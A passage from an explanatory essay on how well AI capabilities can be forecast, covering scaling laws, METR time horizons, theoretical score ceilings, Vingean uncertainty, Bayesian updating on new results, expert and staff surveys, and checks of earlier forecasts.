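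It is harder to predict what a model will be able to do with that skill. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests that another team had given to a range of models. On 18 of them (39%), scores rose smoothly as perplexity improved, so small models were a good guide to larger ones. On the others, scores fell, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed low for a long stretch and then rose sharply.

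Someone who extrapolated from the small models would have missed sudden gains as well as stalls. Some stalls result from the experiment's design. One set of models showed no improvement on a test of yes-or-no questions because their perplexities were too similar, but a set with a wider range showed the trend. Lourie and colleagues add that better methods may make such predictions more reliable.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple curve in controlled experiments, but that training after pretraining can shift it substantially even when the computing power used for pretraining stays the same. Extrapolations based only on pretraining will miss such gains.

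Errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective computing power by multiplying 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. This gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. Suppose the true figure could be anything from 5 to 15. The highest estimate of effective computing power would then be three times the lowest after one year, and about 59,000 times the lowest after ten.

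*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a more basic objection. The 2026 review says that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Sometimes the formula even rules out a plateau. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to benchmark scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*ax* + *b*)))

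Here *x* is whatever the forecaster uses to predict the score, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit past results. If *a* is positive, the curve approaches 100% as *x* grows. Even if AI could never solve more than 70% of the tasks, a forecaster using this curve would predict that it would eventually solve nearly all of them. So the forecast can't be evidence against a ceiling below 100%, because the formula assumes there isn't one.

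### The METR time horizon

METR measures AI ability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. It was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

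We can use the last two figures to check the trend. Twelve hours is 14.4 times as long as 50 minutes, or nearly four doublings, which should have taken about 27 months. They took only about a year, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Someone who had trusted the trend would have been right that progress would continue but would have expected it to be much slower.

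Part of the difference may come from changes to the test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems' scores on two versions of METR's measure. A doubling on the older version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the newer one. If that relationship holds generally, scores that double every seven months on the older version would double every 5.8 months on the newer one. Seven systems are too few to make this correction precise.

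A more serious problem is that the measure covers only certain kinds of computer work. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Another AI might also be far better at the tested skills, solving harder problems with less computing power. So an infinite horizon wouldn't show that an AI was as intelligent as a person, or that AI could get no better.

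The length of a task is also a poor guide to how hard it is. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an online critique, asks whether a time horizon could describe what made Isaac Newton or James Watt so productive. Very few of the many people who can work on a project for a month could have invented calculus, however long they had.

METR (2026) cautions that a 50% horizon of ten hours doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task to AI, because some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. It adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work AI can take over, because failures on longer tasks may take people more time to fix. According to Ord, no task in the test takes people more than 16 hours, so the present version can't measure horizons longer than that.

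Researchers can depend less on any one test by combining many. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale. It extrapolates the trend to October 2028 and forecasts a three-year gain about twice the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It calls this forecast naive, because the trend might slow or AI research by AI might speed it up. The forecast compares future models with past models, so we would need other evidence to tell how far ahead of people they would be.

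### What theory can rule out

Theory can set an upper limit on the abilities of a system that nobody has built. AIXI gives a very general limit, but it helps little in practice because real machines may fall far short of it. Limits on particular tasks can tell us more.

On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in AI research, a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a standard set by human experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calculates from the maximum for each problem that a perfect solver would average about 1.82, so an AI can beat the experts' standard by at most about 0.82 points on average. By the end of 2025 the best AI score was 1.13, though on only five of the seven problems. Some forecasters had predicted scores above the theoretical maximum, probably because they hadn't considered that there was one.

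For most important abilities, nobody can calculate such a maximum. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, illustrates a convincing limit with travel to the Moon. A taller tower gets someone closer to the Moon, and a balloon gets them closer still, but physical laws explain why neither will ever reach it. Carlini, who studies the security of AI systems, knows of no such law for language models. He has found only a series of abilities that people expected models never to have, and models now have many of them.

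### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Yudkowsky argues that we can sometimes predict whether a more intelligent agent will succeed even when we can't predict what it will do. If you could foresee every move by Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. So if Deep Blue plays better than you, you can't foresee all its moves, but you can still be confident that it will beat you.

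*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work about AI, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge had tried to write a story about someone with greatly amplified intelligence, but an editor rejected it and told him nobody could write such a story.

Arbital uses an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue to show that predicting moves is different from predicting results. In each position, you give a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue uses your probabilities to choose a move at random. Your prediction of the next move is then the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Even if you always gave a 50% chance to the move Deep Blue would choose, RandomBlue would choose the same move as Deep Blue 40 times in a row only about once in a trillion games.

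You should also react differently to surprises from the two players. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, so you should expect to do even worse than you had thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder, and you should expect to win sooner.

The argument fails in very simple games such as tic-tac-toe, where a careful player never loses. It works well in chess, but only because we have a record of past games. We expect Stockfish to beat a grandmaster because similar programs have beaten strong players many times at the same game.

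When those conditions change, the record becomes a worse guide. The chess engine Leela usually loses slow games to the best players if it starts without a rook, and the Go program KataGo lost to a weak program that exploited a flaw in it. Outside games, people and AI rarely start with equal resources, and opponents can look for flaws or change the rules.

People also may not know an AI's goal, whereas Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win. Arbital replies that we can recognise competence without knowing the goal. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know why. That is a fair reply, but we recognise the cables because we already understand electricity. We might not recognise competence that depended on principles we hadn't discovered.

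Nobody can replay an election or a war a thousand times from the same position, so the best substitute for a chess record is probably a record of many different contests. Researchers could, for example, give an AI and twenty human teams £10,000 each and see which made the most money legally in a year. They could repeat the contest with less money for the AI, or with people trying to obstruct it. If more capable AIs kept winning under many different rules, we would have good reason to expect a still more capable one to win a new contest, but less reason to expect it to defeat a government, because none of the contests would have involved nearly that much opposition.

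The claim that a superintelligence would win also becomes meaningless if people call an AI superintelligent only after it has won. To test the claim, we have to measure the AI's ability on other tasks first, then state its goal, its resources and its chance of success. Suppose someone estimates that an AI has a 90% chance of winning each of ten separate contests, and it wins five. That result is about 165 times as likely if the true chance was 50% as if it was 90%. Nobody can run this test on a superintelligence yet, but people can already test whether more capable AIs win more often, and by how much.

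### Naming results in advance

Carlini asks anyone who thinks language models have a fundamental limit to write down a specific thing the models will never do, and to admit the mistake if a model later does it. He made such a mistake himself in about 2021, when he was fairly sure that a program trained to predict the next word could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

Carlini suggests several limits a sceptic might set on what models can do, and says models had already partly passed most of them by March 2025. One is that a model can't do better than the examples it learned from, but researchers have trained language models on games by weak chess players and found that the models played better than anyone in those games. Carlini thought producing new knowledge might be the last barrier, but he found new knowledge hard to define because most new ideas apply old ones to a different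 problem.

Whether AI has produced "new knowledge" depends on the definition. If the term includes proofs that nobody had found before, AI's mathematical results of 2026 qualify. Someone who means new basic concepts, as Lerchner does, can say that AI still hasn't produced any. Both definitions are reasonable, but a sceptic who switches from one to the other after seeing the results has not made a prediction.

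People who expect superintelligence should also say what would change their minds. The table gives a possible test for each of the main views.

| View | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI ability will stop near the best people | Bots lead the best human forecasting teams by ten points on Metaculus for several seasons |
| AI ability will go far beyond people | Scores in several fields stay near those of the best people for years, although computing power keeps growing and the tests have room for higher scores |
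| Greater intelligence brings little power | More capable AIs repeatedly beat well-run human teams by a wide margin, starting with the same money and access |
| Greater intelligence brings great power | Large gains in ability make almost no difference in such contests |

None of these results would be conclusive. If bots did badly at forecasting, for example, they might just be using a poor method. But people who agreed on the tests beforehand would find it harder to explain away a result they disliked.

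It also helps to agree beforehand on what a result would mean. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI achieved certain hypothetical results in tests of AI research. Two people can agree about what AI will score but disagree about whether the score matters, and questions like these can reveal that disagreement before anyone knows the score.

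### How much should one result change our minds?

We can use Bayes' rule to revise our beliefs after an observation. We multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how probable the observation would be if that hypothesis were true. Then we divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose an AI has just caught up with the best people in some field. We consider three hypotheses about fields in general: they have a ceiling near the level of the best people, modest headroom above that level, or large headroom. We initially give each a probability of one third. Two years later, the AI is clearly ahead of the best people. The likelihoods below are invented.

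| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling near the best people | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 7% |
| Modest headroom | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 36% |
| Large headroom | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 57% |

The result makes a ceiling near the best people much less likely, but it does little to distinguish modest from large headroom. It is also less decisive for someone who strongly favored the ceiling beforehand. A person who began with 80% on the ceiling and 10% each on modest and large headroom would end with 38% on the ceiling, 24% on modest headroom and 38% on large headroom.

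A further success is weaker evidence against a ceiling if it has the same cause as an earlier one. If AI also pulls ahead in a second field, and the two fields are independent, the chance of a ceiling falls from 7% to 1%. But the same model may have succeeded in both for the same reason, such as a new training method that works well wherever a computer can check the answers. In the extreme case, success in one field guarantees success in the other, and the chance of a ceiling stays at 7%.

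Choosing easy fields weakens the evidence in a different way. Suppose we looked at this field only because AI was likely to do well in it. AI might then have a 60% chance of getting ahead in it even if most fields had a ceiling near the best people, compared with 80% if fields generally had modest headroom and 90% if they had large headroom. The next table shows how much these details matter when each of the three possibilities starts with a probability of one third.

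| Observation | Ceiling near the best people | Modest headroom | Large headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets ahead in one field | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| AI does not get ahead in that field | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| AI gets ahead in two independent fields | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| AI gets ahead in two fields that are partly dependent | 5% | 33% | 63% |
| AI gets ahead in one field chosen because it is easy | 26% | 35% | 39% |
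| AI gets ahead in at least one of ten independent fields | 25% | 38% | 38% |

For the partly dependent fields, success in the first raises the likelihoods in the second to 0.55, 0.75 and 0.9, moving each one halfway to certainty. The last row assumes that a journalist reports one success without saying how many of the other nine fields also had one. Even if AI's ceiling were near the level of the best people, it would have a 65% chance of getting ahead in at least one field out of ten. The journalist's report should therefore change our minds much less than a success in a field somebody had named beforehand.

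Lack of independence between results is a problem in the evidence on AI progress. Costa collected 71 quantitative results and found that 52 of them, or 73%, came from METR's time horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to having 1.85 equally represented sources. METR's results are still valuable, but if its choice of tasks favours AI, the same bias could affect all 52. Costa's collection is incomplete, so the proportion may differ in the literature as a whole.

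### What experts and insiders expect

Someone who can't weigh all this evidence might rely on experts instead. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters when artificial general intelligence would arrive. To qualify, an AI had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

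In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the two expert figures suggest a roughly 40% chance by 2050.

An AI that met this standard would far outperform a typical person, but it could still level off near the best specialists. The panel's estimates of AI's impact are more relevant to power. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. These are guesses about society as a whole, so they also depend on how quickly people adopt AI.

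People who build AI expect much faster progress than the public does. In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. A separate poll in September found a public figure of 44%.

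TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* points out that staff and outsiders largely agreed about what AI could already do. About a quarter of each group thought that it could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. They disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. Staff might know something that outsiders don't, since they use the newest models every day, but if that access explained the disagreement, the two groups should have disagreed about the present too.

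Staff also have an interest in the answer because Anthropic's value depends on what investors expect from AI, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to work there. These are reasons to give the 91% figure less weight, but they don't show that it's wrong. We can check one of the survey's predictions fairly soon. Nine in ten staff expected AI to carry out a scientific study by itself by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

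### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks some of the predictions from its 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters also estimated the risk of human extinction. It reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

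The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. People with accurate short-term forecasts also didn't share any particular view of long-term risks, so we can't use the results to decide whose view of superintelligence to trust.

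Forecasts in the panel's current survey went out of date even faster. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR announced a result of 3.1 hours.

The median expert on the same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Spread evenly over those years, that is about 4% a year. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a year after the report came out. One early success doesn't prove that 60% was a bad estimate, but it should make us suspect that the experts underestimated the pace of progress.

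People who already expected rapid AI progress did better on some forecasting questions. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, what the best AI would achieve by the end of the year. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
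| SWE-Bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters predicted scores on two of the benchmarks almost exactly and underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so five fairly good forecasts are weaker evidence of skill than they look. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the results don't favour either group's view of the longer term.

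Enthusiasts can also expect progress to be faster than it is. AI Futures Project checked its own scenario, AI 2027, early in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress had been at about 65% of the predicted pace. So progress in 2025 was much faster than superforecasters had expected in 2022, but slower than in one of the best-known scenarios of rapid progress. All of these checks cover a few years at most, and they can't show how well anyone can forecast the abilities of an AI far beyond people.

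### Carlini's case for wide error bars

Given this record, Carlini argues that people should take very different futures seriously. In March 2025 he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if, in five years, they were only cheaper and somewhat better. He thought an outcome between these two was more likely than either.

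He can't see any clear limit on language models, but he expects that something, he doesn't know what, will eventually stop their rapid growth, because technologies usually run into unforeseen problems when people scale them up enormously. He is also unsure who has the burden of proof. He thinks that if a trend has held while its inputs grew a millionfold, perhaps the person who expects it to end should explain why.

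The American space programme shows how a trend can end for reasons that have little to do with what is possible. Carlini notes that NASA's funding grew tenfold in its first three years and fourfold in the next four. Someone in the 1960s might reasonably have expected a base on the Moon and people on Mars. Instead, the government halved NASA's share of its spending within about five years, and by the time Carlini wrote, nobody had walked on the Moon since 1972. AI companies also depend on rapidly growing budgets, so progress could slow because investors lose patience. We would learn little from such a slowdown about how intelligent a machine could be.

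Carlini's argument works best against people who are nearly certain. It still allows some outcomes to be more likely than others, and error bars to narrow as evidence comes in. He expected that if AI was going to improve itself rapidly, researchers would show within a year or two how to train new models on the output of existing ones. He listed disappointing new models, little gain from further training, and a shortage of funding among the signs of a plateau.

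By late 2026 there was more evidence for rapid progress. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI is already improving the training data for its successors, and the year's mathematical results went far beyond what models could do when Carlini wrote. But this doesn't yet rule out the plateau he described, because he had imagined growth continuing for another year or two first, and his five-year period runs until March 2030.
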